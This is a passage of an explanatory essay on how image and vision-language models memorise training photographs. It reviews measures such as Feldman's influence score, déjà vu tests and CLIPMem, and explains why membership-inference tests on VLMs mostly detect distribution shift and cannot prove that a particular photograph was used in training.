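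Photographs of places are likely to follow the same pattern, with a few famous views and a huge number of obscure ones. A training set might contain a single picture of a remote valley, captioned with the valley's name. A model that memorises the link between picture and name will identify that picture correctly, and it may also identify another visitor's picture of the valley. If it does, it has generalised to the second photograph by memorising the first.

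Feldman also cites results from training with differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any single example can affect the model. On photographs of house numbers, a model trained this way was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained normally. On handwritten digits, which vary much less, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. The larger drop on the more varied images is what one would expect if memorisation helps with rare cases. But differential privacy works by adding noise during training, which might reduce accuracy for other reasons.

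Feldman and Zhang looked for more direct evidence by measuring influence, which is the effect of a training image *x* on the model's answer about a different image *z*:

infl(*x*, *z*) = P(correct on *z*, after training on *S*) − P(correct on *z*, after training on *S* without *x*)

Memorisation is the special case in which *x* and *z* are the same image, and *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, defines it this way. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and for 1,298 of these only one training image had such a large effect. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Some may have been near-duplicates, which are known to occur across ImageNet's training and test sets.

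These pairs matter for private photographs because a model can be right about a picture it never trained on by relying on one particular training image it memorised. However, this was true of only a small share of ImageNet's test images.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists experiments with images and text that support the theory, but says it is unclear how well the theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorising errors can make a model worse if the data contain many of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorising rare examples can help a model with new combinations of them. Similarly, a model that had memorised one picture of a little-known monument and another of unusual weather might be better at recognising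 the monument in that weather.

### The déjà vu test

Training a large model thousands of times is infeasible, so researchers have looked for tests that need only two training runs. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) studied image encoders trained by self-supervised learning (SSL), which uses images without labels. Many of these encoders learn to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture, so a patch of water from a picture of a swan could end up with an embedding close to that of the swan itself.

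The test has six steps:

1. Divide ImageNet's training images into three sets with no overlap: A, B and a "public" set.
2. Train one model on A and a reference model on B, using the same method.
3. Choose a picture from A and cut out the largest piece of background that includes no part of the labelled object.
4. Compute the embedding of this piece with the model trained on A, and find the pictures in the public set with the closest embeddings. Their labels supply the guess about the missing object.
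5. Do the same with the reference model, which has not trained on the chosen picture.
6. Repeat this for many pictures and compare how often the two models are right.

The reference model accounts for ordinary correlations. If the background shows a basketball player, for example, any competent model may guess that the missing object is a basketball. Meehan and colleagues count only the extra accuracy of the model trained on A as déjà vu memorisation.

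In one case, the background was a patch of water from a picture of a dam. The reference model matched it with things often found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines. The model that had trained on the picture matched it only with dams. ImageNet has a single label for badgers, but in other examples the matches for a background showed the same species, European or American, as the picture it came from.

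Most of the experiments used a training method called VICReg. On the 1% of pictures about which it was most confident, the VICReg model was right nearly 95% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels. The reference model also did much better than chance, but was clearly less accurate than the VICReg model. Meehan and colleagues also compared the two models on the 20% of pictures about which each was most confident. The gap in accuracy was under 10 percentage points after 250 passes through the training data and over 30 points after 1,000.

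They then estimated how many pictures the model had memorised. After 1,000 passes, the model was right and the reference model wrong for more than 15% of the training pictures. The reverse happened for less than 5%, presumably by luck. Luck should favour both models equally, so they subtracted 5 from 15 and concluded that the model had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

This comparison is rougher than Feldman's because the two models differ in their whole training sets, not just in one picture. There is also only one model of each kind, so chance differences between runs can affect the result for any single image. Memorisation varied widely with the training method. Across six methods, the gap for the most confident 20% ranged from 8 to 33 percentage points, and methods with similar accuracy on ordinary tests could differ greatly in memorisation.

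### From backgrounds to captions

*Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) adapts the test to CLIP by using a picture's caption instead of its background. A caption rarely mentions everything in a picture, so a model that can recover the unmentioned objects from the caption may have memorised the picture.

This test also used two models trained on separate data, the second serving as a reference. Both searched a public collection for the images that best fitted each caption in the first model's training set. An object detector listed the objects in those images, and the researchers counted how many also appeared in the picture originally paired with the caption. A caption such as "a table full of fruits and vegetables" will lead either model to pictures of apples and carrots, so the sign of memorisation is that the first model finds more of the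 original picture's objects than the reference model does.

With 10 million training pairs from LAION, the share of pictures for which the trained model gave more precise results was 9.1 percentage points larger than the share for which the reference model did. When Jayaraman and colleagues hid a random 30% of the words in each caption during training, the gap shrank to 3.4 points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. A small number of pictures accounted for the strongest memorisation.

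In the CLIP experiments, memorisation declined as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. Meehan and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no change between 100,000 and 500,000 images. It is therefore hard to predict from these experiments how much a commercial model trained on billions of images memorises, though the CLIP results suggest that the typical image is memorised less when the training set is larger.

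Nobody can train a reference model for every large model already in use, so *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler substitutes. For image encoders, one substitute is an ordinary classifier trained to guess the object from the background. Another combines a program that lists what is visible in the background with a formula that estimates which object usually appears with those things. For CLIP, a ready-made text model searches a public collection for captions similar to the picture's own. The method then predicts that the picture contains the same objects as the pictures with those captions.

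The tests that need less computation gave similar totals to the original one. They also made it possible to test published models, which had memorised less than the same kinds of model trained on a smaller part of the data. Results for individual images were much less reliable. The reference models agreed on whether the object could be inferred from the background for only about 40% of images, so different versions of the test could give different answers about whether an encoder has memorised a particular photograph. All versions also need a list of training images to test, so most commercial models can't be tested.

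### CLIPMem

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, proposed a score for CLIP that needs neither an object detector nor a public collection of images. It is closer to Feldman's definition. For an image *I* with caption *T*, the researchers first measure how well a model *f* has learned to match the two:

align(*f*, *I*, *T*) = similarity of *I* and *T* − average similarity of *I* to unrelated captions − average similarity of *T* to unrelated images

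They compute the same quantity for a model *g* that did not train on the pair, and subtract:

CLIPMem(*I*, *T*) = align(*f*, *I*, *T*) − align(*g*, *I*, *T*)

If the caption plainly describes the picture, both models match the two well and the difference is small. CLIPMem measures a difference in similarity, while Feldman's score measures a difference in the probability of a correct answer, so 0.4 doesn't mean the same thing on both scales.

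To avoid training a new model for each pair, Wang and colleagues divided their data into four groups. Both models trained on one group, only *f* on another, only *g* on a third, and neither on the last. The data came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. Pairs that only *f* trained on averaged a score of 0.438. Pairs that both models trained on scored about the same as pairs that neither trained on, because any effect of training cancels out when both models have it.

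Pictures with wrong or vague captions scored highest. To test this, the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs that only *f* trained on. The shuffled pairs averaged 0.586 and the rest 0.440. A model can learn a false caption only by memorising it, since nothing else in the training set supports it. The same would presumably be true of a picture of Kala Pattar captioned "Patagonia".

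Wang and colleagues then removed the most memorised pairs and trained CLIP again. At first, this made CLIP better at recognising objects in ImageNet than removing random pairs did, but once they had removed somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, it became worse. They suggest that the first pairs removed mainly had bad captions, which harm the model, and that the later ones mainly had unusual pictures, which help it with rare cases. This fits Feldman's argument that a model memorises useful and useless examples together. It also suggests that researchers can sometimes tell the two apart afterwards, even if the learning algorithm could not.

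Which pictures a model memorises depends heavily on how it learned. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP's image encoder with one trained on the same pictures without captions. Out of 5,000 pictures, the 500 that each encoder had memorised most had only 47 in common, when two random selections of 500 would share about 50. Showing that one model has memorised a photograph is therefore weak evidence that another has, even if both trained on it.

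How much an encoder appears to memorise also depends on the score used. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared the déjà vu test with SSLMem, an earlier score on which CLIPMem builds. The two generally ranked the datasets in the same order but disagreed about encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The déjà vu test scored these much higher than other encoders. The suggested reason is that such training creates strong links between backgrounds and objects, and the déjà vu test is especially sensitive to those links.

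### Definitions based on observation and on information

A simpler definition depends only on what was in the training data. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a location from its coordinates, using Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. They call it geospatial memory when a model recovers the description of a location from training, and spatial generalisation when it correctly describes a location in an area withheld from training. The experiments involve text and coordinates, not photographs.

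One of the models was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers scored its descriptions of Los Angeles by how closely they matched the real ones in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. With the coordinates given as text, the model scored 0.558 at training locations and 0.533 in withheld areas. With the coordinates in a numerical form that keeps nearby places close together, it scored 0.556 and 0.552. Descriptions picked at random scored 0.441 at the training locations.

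This definition is easy to apply to a known training set, but it does not separate memorisation from generalisation in Feldman's sense. Suppose a model trained on a flat near the beach and now describes it as a short walk from the sea. Chu and colleagues would count this as memory, even if the model could have worked it out from the neighbouring flats. In their results, the model did almost as well in withheld areas as at training locations, so it could probably have described many of the training locations without having trained on them. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different places.

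The opposite error is also possible. A model could describe a withheld area by repeating the description of the nearest training location, and if it scored well, the definition would count that as generalisation. Chu and colleagues checked for this by copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations. This scored 0.521, and most of their models scored higher. They also controlled only their own stage of training, so the original models might already have been trained on text about the withheld areas. That seems not to have helped much, since the models described even the training locations poorly before the extra training.

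A different approach measures memorisation as an amount of information. Morris and colleagues developed it for language models in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). It draws on Kolmogorov complexity, as Chaudhuri explains in *Principled Approaches to Measuring Memorization*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A text that is easy to predict needs only a short program. If a trained model makes a text easier to predict, the text takes fewer bits to describe with the model's help, and the number of bits saved measures how much information the model contains about it.

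Some of that saving comes from general knowledge, so Morris and colleagues subtract what a reference model would save. In an invented example, a caption takes 200 bits to describe without help, 120 bits with a reference model that has learned English and geography but not this caption, and 30 bits with the trained model as well. The trained model's memorisation of the caption is then 120 − 30 = 90 bits, and the other 80 bits of the 170-bit saving count as generalisation. Researchers can only estimate these lengths, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

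Measuring memorisation in bits has the advantage of capturing partial memorisation, such as when a model retains half of a caption. But choosing one spot out of a million takes only about 20 bits, so a model could memorise the location of a photograph while retaining almost nothing else about it. The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model contains little information about Nepal, ordinary knowledge of Nepal will look like memorisation.

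The table compares how the three definitions would treat correct answers about three photographs.

| Definition | One of thousands of Eiffel Tower photographs in the training set | The only photograph of a remote valley in the training set | A new, unpublished photograph of the same valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (Feldman) | Not memorised, because the other photographs are enough | Memorised, if the model would fail without it | No score of its own, but the training photograph may have a large influence on the answer |
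| Observation-based (Chu and colleagues) | Memory | Memory | Memory if the unit is the place, generalisation if the unit is the photograph |
| Information-based (Morris and colleagues) | Few bits, because a good reference model also knows the tower | More bits, unless the reference model knows the valley | Depends on whether the reference model knows the valley |

The counterfactual definition is the most useful for explaining an answer because it describes what the answer depends on. The observation-based definition describes the training data, and the information-based one describes what the model has retained.

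### Applying the definitions to an unpublished photograph

As far as anyone knows, Piper's photograph of Marina State Beach was not in o3's training set. Feldman's score is defined only for training examples, so the photograph doesn't have one. If we applied the formula anyway, the result would be 0 however o3 reached its answer, because there would be no photograph to remove from the training set, so the score would not show that o3 worked out the location from the sand and the sky.

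The influence of other photographs is more relevant, but measuring it one photograph at a time can be misleading. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 pictures of the beach. Removing any one would change almost nothing, because 999 would remain. Each picture would therefore have an influence close to 0, even if the model could not recognise the beach with all 1,000 removed. The same problem arises with two copies of one photograph.

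The better question is what would happen if every picture of the place were missing. If *G* is the group of all training pictures of that place and *z* is the unpublished photograph, a score for the whole place would be

place(*G*, *z*) = P(correct on *z*, after training on *S*) − P(correct on *z*, after training on *S* without *G*)

This extends Feldman's definition, which covers single examples. A high value would indicate place-level memorisation, meaning the model recognises the place because it trained on pictures of it. Suppose a model names the beach in 90% of runs with the full training set. If that fell to 20% without the 1,000 pictures, the place-level score would be 0.70. If it fell only to 80%, the score would be 0.10, and the model would mostly be relying on something else, such as pictures of similar beaches or text about the California coast.

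A model that relies on place-level memorisation still generalises from old photographs of a place to a new one, but not from other places to that place. Such a model would help strangers locate a holiday picture mainly if other people had photographed the same place, whereas a model that can work out locations from general clues would help them almost anywhere.

Anyone who used this score would have to decide where the place ends. The group of removed pictures could cover only Marina State Beach, all of Monterey Bay, or the whole coast of California. Accuracy would probably fall further as more pictures were removed, as it did in the CLIP experiments when researchers went from removing close matches to removing a whole style. A place-level score therefore means little unless the researchers say which pictures they removed.

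The other choice is how close an answer must be to count as correct. A model trained without any pictures of the beach might still recognise the central California coast but miss the exact beach. The memorisation score would then be high if a correct answer had to be within 1 km, and low if it could be within 200 km. Both scores would be right, and together they would show that a model trained with the pictures had inferred the region and memorised the exact beach.

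### Why outsiders cannot compute the score for a closed model

To compute a place-level score, a researcher would have to find and remove every picture of the place in the training set, then retrain the model several times. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model because they have neither the training set nor the full training method.

The developer would have difficulty finding all the pictures of the place to remove from the training set. Captions and coordinates would identify some of them, but a photograph of bare rocks captioned "day nine, exhausted" would be easy to miss, and leaving it in might make the score too low. The developer would also have to decide whether to remove written descriptions of the place. If these stayed, the score would measure only the effect of the pictures.

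The leading models are also too expensive to retrain several times for one beach. Feldman and Zhang's method, which leaves out a different random 30% of the images for each model, doesn't solve this. If a place has just 10 pictures, the chance that a given model has trained on none of them is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million. Even among 2,000 models, there would almost certainly be none that had missed all 10. Leaving out whole places at random would work better, since every model would then lack all the pictures of some places, but each model would still need a complete training run.

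Retraining only part of the model takes less compute but may not reveal memorisation. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on a full collection of small pictures, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, apparently because most of the memorisation had happened in the earlier layers. Their result is a reason to doubt any VLM test that removes pictures from the final stages of training but keeps a vision encoder already trained on them.

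An outsider also cannot use another company's model as the reference. If GPT-6 Astra recognised a beach and a rival model did not, the rival might have trained on fewer pictures of that beach, or it might be worse at geolocation. The comparison in the déjà vu test works because the researchers trained both models the same way and knew which pictures each had trained on.

Researchers could run the experiment on a small open model by adapting the design that Wang and colleagues used for captions. They would divide a set of places into groups, train two models that each lack a different group, and test both on new photographs of all the places. Each model would serve as the reference for the places that only the other had trained on. The result would show how much that kind of model depends on having trained on pictures of a place, but not why o3 recognised Marina State Beach.

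## Inferring from a model's output whether an image was in its training data

Someone who can neither search the training set nor retrain the model can still query it and guess from its behaviour whether an item was in its training set. This is called membership inference, and it relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training data from its predictions on new data. They showed that classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable, including in a test with hospital discharge records.

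Researchers have since reported high success rates for VLMs too. Most of that success seems to come from the choice of test images.

### How a membership test works

A typical test of a VLM has five steps:

1. Give the model the image with an instruction such as "Describe this image".
2. Record the answer and, if the service reveals them, the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word).
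3. Turn these into a single number, the membership score.
4. Do the same for reference images that are known members and known non-members, and choose a threshold that separates the two groups.
5. Classify the image as a member if its score is on the members' side of the threshold.

The fourth step is difficult with a commercial model. Outsiders don't know for certain that any particular image was in the training data, so they usually assume that the developer used some popular public dataset.

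Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. They also report the true-positive rate, which is the share of members that the test flags, at a threshold where the test wrongly flags 5% of non-members (the false-positive rate). Random guessing would give an AUC of 50% and a true-positive rate of 5%.

### The main scores

**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to the model. If the model gave the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

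perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Low perplexity counts as a sign that an image was in the training data. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10.

To test whether a document was in the training data, an auditor can compute the document's perplexity. A photograph has no text to score, and the auditor rarely knows what caption it had in training. Most methods therefore score the model's own description of the photograph, or the instruction that follows the photograph in the prompt. The score then measures the model's confidence in those words, which is only indirectly related to whether the photograph was in the training data.

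**Min-K%** uses only the least likely tokens, since words such as "the" are easy to predict in any description:

Min-K% = average of log *p*ᵢ over the K% of tokens with the lowest *p*ᵢ

With K = 10 and a description of 20 tokens, the score is the average over the two least probable tokens. A high score suggests that the image was in the training data.

**MaxRényi-K%** also takes into account the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position in the text, it computes the Rényi entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability:

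*H* = log(*q*₁^α + *q*₂^α + …) / (1 − α)

Here *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next, and α is a setting, often 0.5. The entropy is 0 if the model was certain and log 2 if it was evenly split between two tokens. The method averages the K% of positions with the highest entropy, and a low average suggests that the image was in the training data.

**Agreement between repeated descriptions** needs only the text of the answers. The auditor asks for several descriptions of the same picture and measures how similar they are. Tang, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *DistractMIA*, compare the sets of words *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ in each pair of descriptions, leaving out very common words:

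agreement = average over all pairs of |*W*ᵢ ∩ *W*ⱼ| / |*W*ᵢ ∪ *W*ⱼ|

If one description contains "boat, harbour, fog" and another "boat, harbour, crane", they share two of four words and score 0.5. High agreement suggests that the model has a fixed idea of the picture, perhaps from training. (A related test, DIS-CO, asks the model to name the film from which a frame comes.)

All four scores can mislead because a model will describe a sharp photograph of a giraffe confidently and consistently whether or not the photograph was in its training data.

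### A classifier that never queried the model

The standard test for VLMs, VL-MIA, has two parts with 300 members and 300 non-members each. In the Flickr part, the members come from COCO, whose photographs date from before 2014, and the non-members are Flickr photographs from after January 2024. In the DALL-E part, the members are web images from LAION, and the non-members are pictures that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E made from the same captions. Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 80% on this test.

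Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether members and non-members could be told apart without any VLM. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, on half of the pictures and tested it on the rest. On the Flickr part, this "blind" classifier reached an AUC of 99.1% and correctly identified 97.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%. It could not have detected membership, because it had no access to the models being audited.

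COCO has more wildlife and natural scenes, while the newer photographs have more man-made objects, such as ships. Counting the objects in each picture was enough to separate the two groups with an AUC of 82%. In the DALL-E part, where the content was similar, counting objects gave only 53%. But real and synthetic pictures differ in fine texture, and a simple formula based on ten texture measurements reached 99.6%.

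A systematic difference between two sets of images, such as in their date or source, is called a distribution shift. Its presence doesn't prove that membership methods rely on it, since they might detect something else as well. Zhu and colleagues therefore recombined the groups so that each test contained only members or only non-members. One test compared the COCO members with the LAION members, and the other compared the new Flickr photographs with the synthetic pictures. A method that detects only membership should score about 50% on both.

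The table shows the blind classifier's AUC and the highest AUC that any of seven membership methods achieved on any of four open VLMs (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Molmo and Cambrian-1).

| Groups compared | Different membership? | Blind classifier | Best membership method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO and new Flickr photographs | Yes | 99.1% | 95.5% |
| LAION images and DALL-E pictures | Yes | 87.4% | 94.9% |
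| COCO and LAION images | No, both members | 97.3% | 90.9% |
| New Flickr photographs and DALL-E pictures | No, both non-members | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| COCO training and test images, split at random | Yes | 49.0% | 56.8% |

The methods appeared to detect membership almost as well when the groups did not differ in membership. Some AUCs were also far below 50%. On the COCO and LAION images, one method scored 1.7% with Cambrian-1. It separated the groups almost perfectly, but an auditor who applied its usual rule would have got nearly every comparison backwards.

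### The same methods on matched images

The last row of the table reports the fairest test. COCO is officially divided into training and test images, and the four VLMs trained on the training images. Since both sets come from the same collection, they should differ only in whether the VLMs trained on them. Zhu and colleagues took 300 images from each set and confirmed that the blind classifier could not tell the two sets apart.

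They also compared the groups using their own measure, WiRED, which divides the distance between two sets of images by the distance between two random parts of one set. A value near 1 means that the two sets differ about as much as two random parts of the same set. The standard Flickr test scored 2.10, and the matched COCO images scored 0.97.

On the matched images, the highest AUC among about fifty results was 56.8%. With 300 images in each group, chance alone typically moves an AUC by 2 or 3 percentage points, so even the highest result is weak evidence of a real effect. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the methods usually identified fewer than 10% of the images that had been in the training data. No AUC passed 60% on six other datasets of charts, documents and diagrams from later stages of training.

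The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to tell members from non-members using the numbers that each VLM computed internally while describing a picture. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot see these numbers. Even with this access, most AUCs stayed below 65%. They were higher, at around 70% or slightly more, on a dataset of infographics, but the blind classifier's 57% on that dataset suggests that its members and non-members were not perfectly matched. Using longer descriptions or a model with 72 billion parameters made little difference.

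A better classifier might still find what these missed, so Zhu and colleagues estimated the irreducible error. This is the share of mistakes that even a perfect classifier would make, because some members and non-members look the same in the model's internal numbers:

irreducible error = average over all images of (1 − the probability of the more likely status)

If half the images tested were in the training data, the lowest error rate any method could achieve lies between 0 and 50%. The estimates of this rate were mostly between 20% and 30%, which would limit any method to an accuracy of 70–80%.

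The true limit on accuracy may be lower still. The researchers repeated the calculation with an EfficientNet that had not trained on any of the pictures, so its internal numbers could not contain information about membership. The estimated error rate should therefore have been 50%, but for the COCO images it was 22.3%. The procedure evidently finds patterns that separate a few hundred images by accident. Most of the estimates for the VLMs on COCO were no lower than this, so they give little evidence that a much better method is possible.

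### A model with a fully public training set

The COCO experiment still has one weakness. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP vision encoder, and OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training images. If these included COCO's test photographs, the supposed non-members were members too, and no method could have told the groups apart.

In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building a VLM of the same design entirely from public data. They chose 6,000 images, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three training stages. The non-members for the first two stages came from COYO-700M, another web collection from about the same period. Those for the third came from fine-tuning data that the researchers had held out of training.

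They first ran their own blind test with a different image network. It separated the old Flickr groups with an AUC of 94.9% but was much less successful with the new ones. They then tried ten versions of the membership scores, including perplexity, Min-K% and MaxRényi-K%.

| Training stage | Training data | Blind test | Membership methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 2.32 billion images with captions | 55.4% | 45.0–52.6% |
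| Connecting layer | 558,000 images with captions | 58.3% | 40.7–51.3% |
| Fine-tuning on sample questions | 665,000 conversations | 51.5% | 48.4–52.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best method identified 7.8% of the members. Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that performance was at chance level. That fairly describes how useful the methods were, but 40.7% is too far below 50% to be chance with 2,000 images. This result came from the stage where the blind test did best, so it probably reflects a remaining difference between the two web collections.

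The benchmark is also limited to one model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers used only file hashes to check for overlap, so some "non-members" may have had near-duplicates in the training set, which would hide part of any real signal. Still, the result agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues, who used a different model, different images and a different blind test.

Other benchmarks have the same problem as VL-MIA. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports similar blind tests on recent benchmarks for text and images. Most of these benchmarks had severe distribution shifts, and only LAION-MI was mostly unaffected.

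### Why single images are hard, and when inference works

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. VLMs train on huge datasets and often go through them only once, so a single image has little effect, which later training may erase. Developers also replace many web captions with better ones, so the auditor doesn't know the text the model learned to produce. Finally, images vary greatly in quality and complexity, which affects the model's confidence much more than membership does.

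Each reason suggests a setting in which inference might work better.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 for ten passes over images of charts and documents, after which the AUC rose to about 61% for charts and 65% for documents. This setting is relevant to a hospital or company that adapts a model to a small private collection, but less so to a holiday picture among billions of web images.

After only three training passes, the methods performed close to chance when they used the model's own descriptions. When the researchers used the text from training instead, the AUC was 78–79% for charts and 75–77% for documents. A photographer knows the caption she posted with a picture, but she doesn't know whether the developer kept it as the training text.

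An owner may want to know whether a developer trained on a whole album. Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 100 images at a time and found that performance improved markedly, even when the AUC for single images was only slightly above 50%.

The improvement follows from simple statistics, because variation between pictures averages out while any consistent difference remains. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC for sets of *n* images is

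AUC(*n*) = Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(AUC(1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 55% for single images would become about 75% for sets of 30 and 90% for sets of 100.

Averaging strengthens every consistent difference, however, including a distribution shift. On the unmatched Flickr test, Tang and colleagues report that perplexity separated single images with an AUC of 64% on LLaVA-1.5, sets of ten with 90%, and sets of 30 with 97%. These figures are close to what the formula predicts, but they may be due entirely to the distribution shift rather than to membership. Even a random split may put slightly easier pictures in one group by chance. Zhu and colleagues drew all their sets from the same small groups of images, so averaging would have magnified any such difference too.

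The best support for set-based inference comes from text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a controlled study of OLMo 2, a language model whose training data the researchers knew. For most kinds of document, the error rate was too high to accuse a developer of using any particular one, but a few dozen documents were enough to support a claim about a whole collection. The same approach might work for a photo album if the owner has similar pictures that the developer certainly did not use.

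### Newer methods, tested on the same photographs

Several later papers report much better results. The most relevant to a single private photograph is *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (May 2026). Li, Lu and colleagues ask the VLM for one description of the picture and use CLIP to measure how well the description fits. They expect a model to describe its training images more accurately and in more detail. The AUC was 82.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and about 74% for each of the commercial models GPT-4 and Claude 3.

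The members and non-members were not matched. All the tests used the VL-MIA Flickr photographs or larger sets of the same kind, with COCO pictures as members and pictures from 2024 or later as non-members. COCO's photographs show common objects, which may be easier to describe, and CLIP, which does the scoring, may be more familiar with older web pictures. The paper reports tests on blurred, cropped and darkened images, but not a blind classifier or a matched test. For GPT-4 and Claude 3, the COCO pictures are also only assumed to have been in the training set.

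Another result in the paper suggests that the shift matters. With GPT-4, most of the older scores had AUCs well below 50%, and one version of MaxRényi-K% scored 30.6%. Li and colleagues treat this as failure. But a score that ranks the groups in the wrong order so consistently is responding to some difference between them, as happened in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. (GPT-4 reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so the researchers had to approximate the rest, which may also have distorted these scores.)

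A separate problem is that the recommended threshold flags many non-members as members. Li and colleagues set it at the average score of known non-members, so about half of all non-members should score above it. In their LLaVA-1.5 results, the method flagged 90.3% of members and about 51% of non-members.

*DistractMIA* has the same weakness in its main test. The method adds an unrelated object to the picture and measures how much the descriptions change. It reached an average AUC of 91.6% for sets of ten pictures on the Flickr test. Tang and colleagues consider the DALL-E test a harder alternative because it reduces the difference in dates, but texture alone gave 99.6% on that test.

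In *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a test from COCO images in which the training images and the unseen images came from the same distribution. They hide part of an image and ask the model what was there. They describe this method's performance across all their tests as comparable to that of methods that use token probabilities. On the matched COCO images, the token-probability methods were little better than guessing.

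A convincing new method would need to beat a blind classifier and work on matched images. For text, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides a matched test and a deliberately shifted version, so researchers can measure how much a method gains from the shift.

### Whether such a test can prove training

Better test sets would show how well a method works on average, but the owner of a photograph needs to know how likely the method is to be wrong about that photograph. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can work this out for a large commercial model.

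The argument starts from what a proof would require. Suppose an owner shows a judge that a model's score for a photograph *x* is suspiciously high. The judge should ask how often a model that had not trained on *x* would score as high:

false-positive rate = P(score for *x* above the threshold, after training without *x*)

Like the memorisation score in the previous section, this rate depends on retrained models that an outsider cannot produce. Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues object to each:

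- **Newer items.** The auditor measures how often the test flags items created after the training cutoff. These differ from older items, as the Flickr test shows. The result also describes other items, not *x*. Suppose that half of all models trained without *x* would flag it anyway but would flag nothing else. The true false-positive rate for *x* is then 50%, while a test on other items would give 0.
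- **Items from just before and after the cutoff.** These are more alike, but the approach works only for items published around that date. The stated cutoff may be wrong. The developer may also have last visited the relevant website years earlier, in which case none of the items are members.
- **Unpublished alternatives.** An author could compare a published text with drafts that were equally likely to be published. But publication changes the rest of the web. If J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list, a model that had never trained on the books would still find "Harry Potter" more familiar than the rejected names, because of all the reviews and fan pages.

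The same could happen with photographs. A photographer might publish one of two similar views and keep the other unpublished for comparison. If the published view became popular, other people would copy it and write about it, and a model could recognise it more easily than the unpublished one without having trained on the original.

A photograph may also score high because a similar one was in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive result cannot show whether a particular item or a near-duplicate was in the training data. If two trekkers took almost the same photograph and only one published it, a test might flag the other's private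 picture. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) adds that someone could plant material in the training data to cause a false positive.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. Two require the material's owner to act before publishing it. The owner can hide a random string in the material and later test whether it is more familiar to the model than other strings that could have been chosen. If the owner chose the string at random from 1,000 possibilities, counting a top-ten rank as proof gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The owner can also add a watermark, a faint statistical pattern throughout the material, which works on a similar principle. The third is to make the model reproduce a long passage that it could hardly have produced by chance. A VLM that answers only in text can't reproduce a photograph, though it might reproduce a long caption.

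Two later papers offer a different kind of guarantee. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, add a procedure to existing methods that limits the expected share of mistakes among flagged items. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach and argues that testing items one at a time is part of the problem. If such a method flags 50 pictures with an expected error of 10%, about five are probably wrong, but nobody knows which. This may help the owner of a large archive, but not someone with a single photograph. These guarantees also usually depend on known non-members that resemble the items being tested, the condition Zhang and colleagues consider so hard to meet.

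### What a positive result is worth

A test that proves nothing can still provide some evidence. How much depends on the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, and on how likely membership was beforehand:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

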